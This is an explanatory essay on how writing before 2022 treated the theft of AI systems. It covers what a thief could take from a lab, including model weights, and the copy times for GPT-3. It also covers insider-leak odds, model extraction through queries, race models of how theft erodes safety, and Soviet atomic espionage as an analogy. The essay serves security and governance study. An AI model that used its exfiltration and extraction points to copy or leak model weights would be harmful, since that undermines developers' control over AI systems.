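# Theft of AI Systems in Risk and Governance Writing Before 2022

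## What could be stolen from an AI project before 2022

Between 2008 and 2021, philosophers, security researchers, policy analysts and government commissions considered what would happen if someone stole from an advanced AI project. Some had in mind ordinary companies protecting their products. Others were thinking of a project close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, where a theft might determine who built AGI first. "Theft" covered very different losses, because a thief could take a project's ideas, code, data, trained model, or staff who knew how to repeat the work. Depending on what was taken, the thief could have a working system within days or still be years away from one.

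### How a neural network is made

Older AI programs held much of their knowledge in instructions that people wrote. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, recounts that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, drew heavily on what grandmasters had told its programmers. In machine learning, developers instead write a program that learns the task from examples. The dominant form of machine learning in the 2010s was the neural network.

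A neural network is a large calculation. It takes in numbers that represent a text or a picture, multiplies them by other numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output, such as the likely next word. Engineers choose the *architecture*, which is the number of layers and how they connect. The weights start out as random numbers, and *training* sets them. The training program runs the network on some examples, measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process with more examples. The weights are fixed when training ends, and anyone who copies them can run the model without training it.

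Each stage of an AI project produces something that could be stolen. The project starts from *algorithmic insights*, ideas about how to build or train a system, which a person can memorize or write down. Programmers turn these ideas into code, and other staff collect and clean the data. Training then uses the code, the data and a great deal of computing to produce the weights. The people involved also gain *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to write down and therefore hard to steal as a document.

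CSET counts data, algorithms and computing power as the three components of deep learning. Ben Cottier's *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* adds talent as a fourth. Computing power differs from the others because a thief cannot copy a data centre. But a thief could copy the model weights, which are the product of computing a project has already done and fit on a disk.

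### What the thief gets and what is still missing

An algorithmic insight can leak in a conversation or when an employee changes jobs. The thief then needs data, computing power and programmers who can make the idea work. The owner will probably never know about the theft. Even if a rival has the same idea a year later, the rival may have reached it independently, because researchers who build on the same earlier work often reach the same result, which Cottier calls multiple discovery.

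Code is stored in files that an intruder can copy quickly. Any engineer who needs the code for ordinary work can copy it too, which makes theft hard to spot. Stolen code saves the thief months of programming, but it does not supply data or computing power, and it may run badly on other machines. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the company OpenAI's language model GPT-3, ends with a list of who did what. Some staff wrote fast routines for graphics chips, others worked out how to split the model across many machines, and others tuned OpenAI's own computing clusters.

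Training data is bulkier. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes of text and GPT-2 on 40, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers. Part of GPT-3's text came from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, so a competitor could get the raw material without stealing it. Cleaning it took more work. Brown and colleagues trained a small program to recognise pages that resembled a trusted collection, used it to filter the crawl, and then removed near-duplicates. A company with data that nobody else can gather, such as recordings from its own test cars, has more to lose. A thief who takes only the data must still write the code and pay for the training run, and an owner who monitors network traffic has some chance of noticing hundreds of gigabytes leaving.

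A thief who has a model's weights does not need to train it. The thief still needs machines to run the model, someone who understands machine learning well enough to set it up, and the architecture. The research institute RAND (2024) considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights because an engineer can memorise it. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind that judgement, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that such requirements are "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of producing the weights.

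The owner of a stolen AI system may not notice the theft, because the original stays where it was. Detection depends on someone watching the systems that hold it. In the SolarWinds affair, which began in 2019, intruders went uncaught for about 14 months, according to Nevo. They hid a back door in the updates of a widely used software product, which 18,000 organisations installed, and went on to work inside more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Copying a weights file is easier to catch than copying a few emails, because the file is large.

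Tacit knowledge is the hardest of these to take all at once. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* summarises a discussion in which one researcher compared training a model of GPT-3's size to a particle accelerator experiment, because separate teams have to run the experiments, maintain the computing infrastructure, develop the algorithms and probe the model for problems. An employer who hires away one engineer gets only one part of that knowledge, and has to find the rest of the team or wait while its own people learn. The hiring is usually legal, and the old employer knows that the engineer has left but not how much knowledge went with them.

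### Two models in numbers

GPT-2 and GPT-3 show that weights can cost a lot to make and still take little effort to copy. A common format stores each weight in two bytes, so GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights take up 3 gigabytes and GPT-3's 175 billion take up 350. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft paper on adapting large models efficiently, also gives 350 gigabytes as the size of a saved copy of GPT-3.

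| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| File size at two bytes per weight | 3 GB | 350 GB |
| Time to copy at one gigabit per second | 24 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Computing used in training | tens of petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days |

A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for one day. Brown and colleagues reach their figure for GPT-3 by counting. Each token (a word or a piece of one) that passes through the network costs one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out the corrections triples that, which makes six operations. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so:

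6 × 174.6 billion weights × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations

The machine just described would need ten years for this, and between a few weeks and a few months for GPT-2. The copying time also grew about a hundredfold between the two models, but only from seconds to less than an hour.

Even OpenAI could not easily train GPT-3 a second time. After training the model, its staff found that a bug had kept their program from removing test questions from long documents such as books, but they left the model as it was because retraining it would have cost too much.

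Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages of text with GPT-3 uses a few cents' worth of electricity. A thief would still need decent hardware. Cottier notes that the best AI chip on the market in 2022 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes five of them just to hold GPT-3. A thief with the full weights could also adapt the model to new tasks. Hu and colleagues did this with GPT-3 by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone, which shrank the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An add-on stolen without the full weights would be unusable.

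How much this matters for AGI depends on what AGI requires, and opinion on that was divided throughout the period. According to the *scaling hypothesis*, enlarging known methods with more computing and data is enough to reach transformative AI, which Cottier defines as AI that brings a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The hypothesis has stronger and weaker forms, and a weak one requires only that the basic approach stay the same. If the hypothesis is right, most of the expense of an advanced system goes into computing, and a thief who takes the weights avoids that expense. If AGI instead requires an idea that nobody has had yet, a page of notes from the laboratory that finds it could be worth more than any weights existing at the time.

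### Theft, leaks and honest replication

*Model theft* means obtaining a model that its owner keeps private, either by copying its files or by rebuilding it from its answers. Rebuilding is called *model extraction* and doesn't require a break-in. The attacker sends many queries to a model that the owner offers online and uses the answers to build an exact or approximate copy. The owner has a record of the queries, but they may look like a customer's.

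Some insiders already have the access that an outsider would need to copy the files. Nevo illustrates the risk with a calculation. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the head of the laboratory is 98% sure that each will stay honest. The chance that all 50 do is 0.98^50, or a little over a third, so a leak is more likely than not. With five employees, the risk falls to about one in ten. The 98% figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that employees decide independently, but it shows why the number of people with access matters so much. If an insider posts the file on the internet, everyone can get it and the owner finds out at once, but a sale to a single buyer may leave no sign.

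A rival can also build a similar model independently, without theft. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's case studies, dates the first model better than GPT-3, Gopher from the London laboratory DeepMind, to December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication. Meta finished a deliberate replica, OPT-175B, after 23 months. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* argues that the main obstacle for others until then was getting enough computing. Stealing GPT-3's weights in May 2020 would therefore have saved DeepMind a few months, and perhaps two years or more for a group that could afford to run such a model but not to train one.

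An owner who suspects that a rival's model is stolen can compare the two models' answers if the rival offers its model to users. The owner can't make this comparison if the thief only runs the copy privately.

### Publishing habits from 2010 to 2019

For most of the 2010s, many of the best-known research models were public, so there was no need to steal them. Laboratories routinely published papers, often with code and weights. In 2013 Google released word2vec, a method for representing words as numbers, along with the numbers it had learned. Researchers at Oxford put the weights of their VGG image networks online in 2014. In 2018 Google released the weights of BERT, a language model that soon became the starting point for much other research. Facebook followed in 2019 with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and that October Google released T5, whose largest version has 11 billion weights.

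The computing used to train model weights that anyone could download for free grew some sixtyfold within about a year. Brown and colleagues calculated that the larger BERT took about 6 petaflop/s-days to train, the larger RoBERTa 49 and the largest T5 382. T5 also took far more computing to train than GPT-2.

Researchers published their work because they wanted colleagues to check, use and cite it, and companies that let them publish found it easier to hire them. But companies did not release the models in their commercial products or their users' data. DeepMind described AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in the journal *Nature* but kept the weights private. A year later it published the method of a stronger successor, AlphaGo Zero, and volunteers began using the paper and donated computers to rebuild that system under the name Leela Zero.

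Toward the end of the decade, AI developers began to guard model weights more closely than ideas. OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, and it offered GPT-3 only as an online service. But the GPT-3 paper still listed the training settings, including the batch sizes and learning-rate schedule, and explained how to filter the data.

Nine cases show what people at the time thought a thief would want:

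- **2008–2014:** strategic analyses of how theft could shrink a leading project's advantage
- **1940s:** Soviet atomic espionage, which later writers used as a model for AI
- **2015–2016:** the founding of OpenAI and Nick Bostrom's analysis of openness
- **2017:** a memo on the security that a safe AGI project would need
- **2018–2020:** governance reports and their recommendations on theft
- **2019–2020:** OpenAI's decisions to withhold the weights of GPT-2 and GPT-3
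- **From 2016:** technical research on copying a model through its answers
- **2018–2020:** criminal prosecutions over trade secrets of self-driving cars
- **2017–2021:** US national security reports on the theft of AI research

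## How theft could shrink a leading project's lead: strategic analyses from 2008 to 2014

### The 2008 debate about leaks

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. Yudkowsky thought a single project could get far ahead of everyone else. An AI that was good at designing AI would improve itself, the improved version would find the next improvements sooner, and a program in one laboratory might outclass the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson also thought growth could speed up enormously, but he expected the whole economy to grow faster together.

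Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about whether one project's discoveries would leak to others. Hanson saw innovation as many small improvements, most of which a firm gets from outside. Firms buy from each other, copy each other's products and hire each other's staff, so a leader rarely gets far ahead. He pressed Yudkowsky to explain why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the others. He also expected projects that shared parts and standards to beat a project that built everything itself.

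Yudkowsky replied that a leak helps only someone who can use it. The ancestors of humans evolved better brains, and chimpanzees living nearby had no way to copy them. An improvement to one AI might likewise be useless in an AI of a different design. Timing also mattered, because a discovery that takes a year to spread arrives too late if the leader needs only a week.

Neither man gave theft much separate attention. They treated it as one of several ways a project's work could spread, along with publication and job changes. But theft bears directly on their dispute, because it gives others what a project had decided to keep to itself. Yudkowsky's point about incompatible designs also would not apply to theft of a complete working program, because the thief could run it without having to fit a borrowed improvement into another system.

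### Bostrom on how big a lead has to be

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) whether one project might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*. In *Superintelligence 7*, her summary of the chapter for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) defines this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a project gains such an advantage depends on how far ahead it is when its AI becomes very capable, and on how quickly the AI becomes that capable.

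For a sense of typical leads, Bostrom tabulated the dates at which different countries acquired major military and space technologies. The gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union include these:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months |
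| Human in space | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 5 years |

The gaps depend partly on what counts as the same technology. The Soviet fusion device of 1953 was a simpler design than the American one, and a comparable Soviet bomb didn't come until 1955. Espionage had already shortened the four-year gap in the first row.

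A lead of a few months can be trivial or overwhelming, depending on the speed of progress. Suppose that the follower takes the same path as the leader, *L* months behind, and that capability doubles every *D* months. The leader is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lag, the leader is 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A theft that cuts the lag to three months reduces these ratios to 1.2 and 8. So theft removes far more of the leader's advantage when progress is fast, although a leader who is still eight times as capable may win anyway. Bostrom made the same point about an accelerating takeoff, in which a project that starts just behind the leader might still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

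Bostrom treated espionage mostly as another way for ideas to spread. Followers hold the leader back if they can copy its innovations, and governments may regulate a successful project or seize its winnings. Other factors favour the leader. A follower that is very far behind may struggle to absorb what the leader is doing, and a project may have less trouble with disloyal staff if AI systems do its work.

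Bostrom also thought that a rival who watched the leader closely might need months to switch to the leader's approach, and the race could be over by then. In the discussion under Grace's summary, a reader using the name Larks objected, asking why a rival with the leader's code couldn't run it as soon as it saw the leader doing so. Larks added that anyone with such good surveillance is probably a government, which could afford a team to reverse-engineer whatever the leader had disguised. Another reader pointed out that Bostrom had written about monitoring a competitor, not about having its code. Years later, Daniel Filan answered that a rival might take a while to accept that its own technology would lose, and that the code might be suited only to the leader's hardware.

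The disagreement comes down to whether the spy learns only the leader's method or brings home a system that is ready to run.

In the chapter, Bostrom presents states mainly as observers of AI projects. A government that foresaw explosive growth in AI capability would have reason to monitor the projects involved and perhaps to take one over. It could easily find large projects, but would have trouble tracing a small one that was secret from the start, and Bostrom thought a small team might be enough if most of the necessary insights were already public. Officials might also miss what was happening, particularly if firms and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous.

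Larks, a reader, saw a further difficulty for any international project. A country that wants to break out of a nuclear agreement has to build reactors and find fissile material, but breaking out of a joint AI project might take only some stolen thumb drives. This is close to the later worry about stolen weights, though Larks did not say what would be on the drives. Larks made the remark in passing, and nobody in the discussion took it further.

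Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a guest section to Grace's post, doubted that such leads were likely. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling or leasing them widely than by hoarding them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to compete with the rest of the world, and he noted in a later comment that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to plunder others successfully, and on this view theft is one of the ordinary pressures that keep a leader from getting too far ahead.

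### Stealing a mind that runs

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), the technologist Peter Eckersley and the philosopher Anders Sandberg examined brain emulation, an AI technology that a thief could steal as a file. A brain emulation is a simulation of a particular brain, made by scanning the brain in enough detail that a computer can reproduce its workings. Eckersley and Sandberg linked the danger of this technology to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

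They were concerned partly with the theft of computing time. Emulation is comparatively safe if computer owners can reliably control what runs on their machines. It is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal, because whoever can break into other people's computers can run more emulations.

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice about openness also depended on computer security. They argued that open research makes emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and permanent. They tentatively favoured the optimistic case, and with it open scientific methods and open source software.

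As a target for theft, a brain emulation would be very similar to the model weights that later writers worried about. It would be expensive to make and cheap to copy, and a thief could run it without understanding how it works. The paper even considers a world in which people scan brains before neuroscience can explain them. An emulation would be more valuable than weights in one respect, because a copy of an engineer's brain would contain that engineer's tacit knowledge. But the copy would also have the engineer's loyalties and might refuse to work.

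People were often concerned about a different harm, however. A Gizmodo article that quoted Sandberg warned that people might make bootleg copies of digital minds, and listed this with erasure and unwanted editing among the wrongs an emulated person might suffer. Someone worried about a stolen language model is usually thinking of what the thief could do with it. Eckersley and Sandberg come closer to that worry because they connect computer security with the balance of power. Even so, their advice depends much more on whether computers in general can be made secure than on how one laboratory should guard one file.

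### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Bostrom's chapter leaves open why a smaller lead should matter to anyone but the leader. One answer is that a leader under pressure takes more risks, an idea that *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

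A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

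**No information.** No team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. The cost is an extra risk *ε* of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, or *ε*/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

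*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

**Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability *x*. A weak team has little chance unless it cuts corners, while a strong one can afford to be careful. The same comparison of gain and cost gives

*s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

For two teams this is *x* / (1 + *e*).

**Public information.** Everybody knows everybody's capability, and the safety of the leading team depends on its lead over the next. For two teams the result follows in a few steps. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the follower has to make up the lead by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below *s* − lead. Its payoff from winning that way is therefore about *s* − lead. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and a rival's success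 is worth 1 − *e*. Overtaking pays only if

*s* − lead > *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > lead / *e*.

The leader can therefore be as careful as lead/*e* without tempting the follower to undercut it. Being less careful than that would add risk and gain nothing. So the leader's safety is

*s* = lead / *e*, with a maximum of 1,

which is the formula in the paper.

More knowledge often makes the race more dangerous. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have:

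| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on enmity and on *µ*, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

### Adding a theft to the model

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss theft, but it is easy to add to their model. In an example with two teams, public information and *e* = 0.8, a leader that is ahead by 0.4 has a safety level of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. The follower has no reason to change its strategy, because winning with a safety level just under 0.1 would be worth about 0.1, and losing is also worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

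Now the follower steals enough to halve the lead to 0.2. If the leader kept its safety at 0.5, the follower could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.3, which is much better for the follower than the 0.1 it gets by losing. The leader has to reduce its safety until overtaking no longer benefits the follower, which happens at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The leader still wins and the follower never builds anything, but the risk of disaster has risen from 50% to 75%.

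A theft may also increase enmity. The victim may come to think worse of a future in which the thief succeeds, and the thief may expect retaliation. This has an effect of its own, even if what the thief took turns out to be useless:

| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Theft halves the lead | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
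| Theft only raises enmity | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Theft does both | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 80% |

Losing half the lead does more damage here than the rise in enmity, partly because enmity was already high and the model caps it at 1.

A theft makes the leader take fewer precautions only if it pushes the lead below *e*. At *e* = 0.8, a leader who is ahead by 1.6 can lose half of that lead and still take every precaution.

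If the thief sells to an outsider, a third team may join the race. Under the no-information formula with *e* = 0.8 and *µ* = 1.6, two teams choose complete safety but three choose a safety level of 0.67, so the newcomer raises the risk of disaster from zero to a third.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might guard private knowledge when enmity or the importance of capability is high, but they warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which reduces enmity. They also list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity, so the paper gives the leader a reason to share some of its technology as well as a reason to prevent theft.

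The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. A lead of 0.4 does not correspond to a number of months, and nobody has a way to measure *e* for two real laboratories. The most important simplification is that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage.

### When luck matters and when spies only look

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed that assumption. In their model of two competing states, the one with the higher score is only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a number *m*, the *decisiveness* of the race:

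probability that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × (score 1 − score 2))).

If state 1's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 73% of the time at *m* = 5 and 88% of the time at *m* = 10. At *m* = 0, the scores make no difference. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, and the leader's safety level is again lead/*e*.

Lower decisiveness usually makes the race safer, because states gain less by cutting corners. It also changes the effect of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat a world where espionage has made secrecy impossible as a case of public information. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. At these lower values, states that discover they are far apart compete less hard, and states that discover they are close have less to gain from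 sacrificing safety at the last minute.

This matters for espionage because a spy may take information *about* a project without taking anything that helps build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of long-range missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the US government learned the real Soviet number, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. A spy who had reported that number earlier might have calmed the race without taking any capability from the Soviet Union.

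These results don't cover cases where only the thief learns more. In the public information case, both sides know each other's capabilities, whereas successful spying often leaves the victim unaware. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave for future work a model in which states choose to spy.

### When catching up makes the race safer

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) pose the most direct challenge to the idea that a smaller lead means more danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper on races between states, they found that a close race can be safer than an uneven one.

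Their race has many rounds. Each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level at the end of each round. In every round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version carries a high risk of disaster, and the weaker version carries a lower risk. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and causes no disasters. A disaster harms both states equally. Losing the race harms a state by *e*, which is always less than the harm from a disaster.

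A state at level 1 can deploy only a basic version that it barely understands. If it reaches level 2, it can deploy something just as powerful that it understands properly. In one illustration, Stafford and colleagues set the risk of disaster per attempt at 11% for a technology at the limit of a state's knowledge and at 1% for one a level below.

A simplified version of the race, in which neither state learns anything along the way, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that enmity is 0.9 and that an attempt with the basic capability has a 14% chance of ending the race, in either victory or disaster. Each attempt by the follower then has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 3% chance of winning. The follower still gambles because, with a disaster counted as −1, gambling is worth −0.85 to it on average, while leaving the race to the leader is worth −0.91. The leader deploys its safer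 version, and the overall risk of disaster is 43%. If the follower instead steals enough knowledge to catch up, both states use the safer version, and the risk falls to 7%.

If enmity is 0.3 instead, gambling is worth −0.57 to the follower and holding back −0.35, so the follower holds back, and the risk is 7% without any theft. In the full model, where the states keep learning, catching up makes such a race more dangerous. Catching up also increases the danger if the follower was previously too weak to have a real chance. Stafford and colleagues warn that an end to secrecy could turn hopeless followers into capable ones and increase risk dramatically. A state that expects to lose its secrets might also hurry to exploit its advantage while it lasts.

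Theft could also interfere with bargains between rivals. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied agreements in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology in return. Whether such an agreement holds can depend on how far ahead the leader is. A follower that has already stolen what the leader would offer has less reason to sign.

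Three assumptions distinguish *Safety Not Guaranteed* from the older model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the older model, the follower is certain to lose and can influence the outcome only by frightening the leader. In the newer one, the follower can deploy a dangerous system itself. The newer model also lets states wait and learn, while the older one has teams choose only once. Finally, knowledge in the newer model increases safety as well as power, so a state that catches up can do the same thing at less risk. In the older model, a gain in capability improves a team's score but makes its AI safer only if the team uses the gain for precautions.

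The last of these matters most for theft, because it depends on what the thief takes. Years of research notes on how a system fails, or an engineer who knows its weaknesses, might move a follower up a level in the way Stafford and colleagues have in mind. Weights alone would give the follower a system as powerful as the leader's but little of the understanding that went into making it. That follower would have caught up in capability but still be behind in safety, and the reassuring result for close races does not cover this case.

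## Soviet atomic espionage as a model for AI

The history of the atomic bomb offered writers evidence, rather than a theoretical model, of how a powerful technology is stolen. Soviet agents worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first bombs with British and Canadian help. In 2021 a researcher on a fellowship from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative published a study of that espionage and what it might imply for AI. The researcher asked which kinds of knowledge a spy can pass on, whereas the race models treat whatever a thief gains as a single quantity.

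### What the spies passed on

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split in a chain reaction, and a device that brings enough of it together before the heat blows it apart. One suitable material, uranium-235, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous factories. The other is plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium and which chemists can extract far more cheaply. But a plutonium bomb is harder to build. A uranium bomb can fire one piece of uranium into another, while a plutonium bomb works by *implosion*, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze the core from all sides at once.

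The Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore, partly because the United States and Britain had cornered most of the world's supply. Plutonium was its cheaper route, which made the implosion design especially valuable. Two physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, each gave the design to the Soviets. The second copy helped persuade the Soviet programme's leaders that the FBI had not planted it. These leaders had reason to believe they would be executed if their first test failed.

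Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, lists the most important spies. With two details from the 2021 study, the list shows how varied their jobs and their information were:

| Spy | Position | Information |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Summary of Britain's 1941 report on the feasibility of a bomb |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British team at Los Alamos | Detailed implosion design, methods of separating uranium |
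| Ted Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Implosion design, methods of separating uranium |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the shaped explosives and the trigger |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at the Oak Ridge uranium plants | Details of the trigger |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Reactor data, tiny samples of uranium |

Ord cites a postwar Soviet estimate that the stolen material came to about 10,000 typed pages. That is enough to include drawings of machinery and experimental measurements as well as general principles.

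Some of the most useful information, however, was very short. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which the uranium was evenly mixed with the material that slows the neutrons, and had calculated correctly that such a reactor would not run on natural uranium. In March 1943 they learned from intelligence reports that the Americans and British were working on reactors that did run on it. They reconsidered their assumption and almost immediately found the right arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice. They also learned from that month's reports that a reactor would produce plutonium and that plutonium could be used in a bomb.

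In 1940 an American team published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. But according to Ord, the Soviets made use of the article only three years later, after spies had alerted them to plutonium.

### Why they spied and why nobody stopped them

Fuchs had been a Communist Party activist in Germany and fled to Britain when the Nazis took power. He was already spying when he joined the British bomb programme's mission to America. He later accepted money from Soviet intelligence, telling his courier that he did so to prove his loyalty. Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He was also a communist, but his stated reason for spying was the balance of power. He thought the Soviet Union should keep up with the American work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference.

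The 2021 study concluded that ideology mattered far more than money. Spies risked decades in prison or execution, and few people would take that risk for a fee. Several also had help from relatives. Ord points out that the wartime alliance made spying easier to justify, because the United States was openly sending the Soviet Union large amounts of equipment and industrial information under the Lend-Lease aid programme. The Soviets called the stolen material "Super Lend-Lease" and flew it out from the same airfield as the aid.

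Fewer than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees were spies. The historian Alex Wellerstein identifies three aims of the project's security: to keep out German and Japanese spies, to keep out the spies of allies such as the Soviet Union, and to prevent scientists, politicians and the public from learning what the project as a whole was doing. The project failed to keep out Soviet spies. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, worried that Congress would discover its huge budget and cut off the money. After the war, he said that his security apparatus had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions, and had not been set up mainly to root out disloyalty.

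The FBI and army intelligence also split responsibility for catching spies, and they were hostile to each other. Many of the best scientists had left-wing sympathies, so stricter vetting would have excluded people the project needed.

The officials in charge did not know that they had failed. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), quotes a page from the project's internal history of 1944, according to which quick investigation had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. American and British codebreakers identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables. They also identified Hall, but he did not confess, and the US government did not prosecute him because it could not use the secret cables in court.

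### How much time the spies saved

The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, so spying saved roughly two to three years. Soviet physicists had made much progress on their own by 1941, which also allowed them to make good use of the intelligence they received.

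Ord reports a common estimate that espionage saved the Soviet atomic programme one to two years. The historian he cites, Richard Rhodes, settles on two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the Americans made it public. But stolen information is worth less without materials. The head of the Soviet programme, Igor Kurchatov, thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year, roughly the same as the lower estimate for the whole spy network.

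Michael Gordin, another historian, doubted that the spies saved any time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he argued that Soviet scientists put so much effort into checking and adapting the stolen data that the net gain is an open question. He accepted that the spies had removed a good deal of uncertainty. The 2021 study argues in response that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, and it gives Holloway's figure some weight because he had studied the Soviet programme most closely. That seems a fair default, but Holloway's estimate is still a guess, since nobody can test how long the programme would have taken without spies.

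Even a small gain from spying may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention, but he agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter it. The author inferred that without spying the Korean War might have come later or not at all. This is plausible but hard to establish, because by 1950 the Communists had also won the civil war in China and American troops had left South Korea.

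### From bomb designs to AI research

The 2021 study sorts knowledge by how easily it can be passed on, with abstract ideas the easiest. If the leading AI project is ahead because of a few such ideas, a single spy could do great damage. Engineering knowledge takes far more pages to record, but the atomic spies showed that a patient network can smuggle out thousands of them.

Tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to transfer through espionage. The author's main example is research taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described how doctoral students pick it up by watching their adviser's face as they propose ideas. A spy can't capture it by photographing documents. The Soviet Union could bring home agents who had worked inside the Manhattan Project, but it did not fully trust those who returned, including Koval, so it made limited use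 of them.

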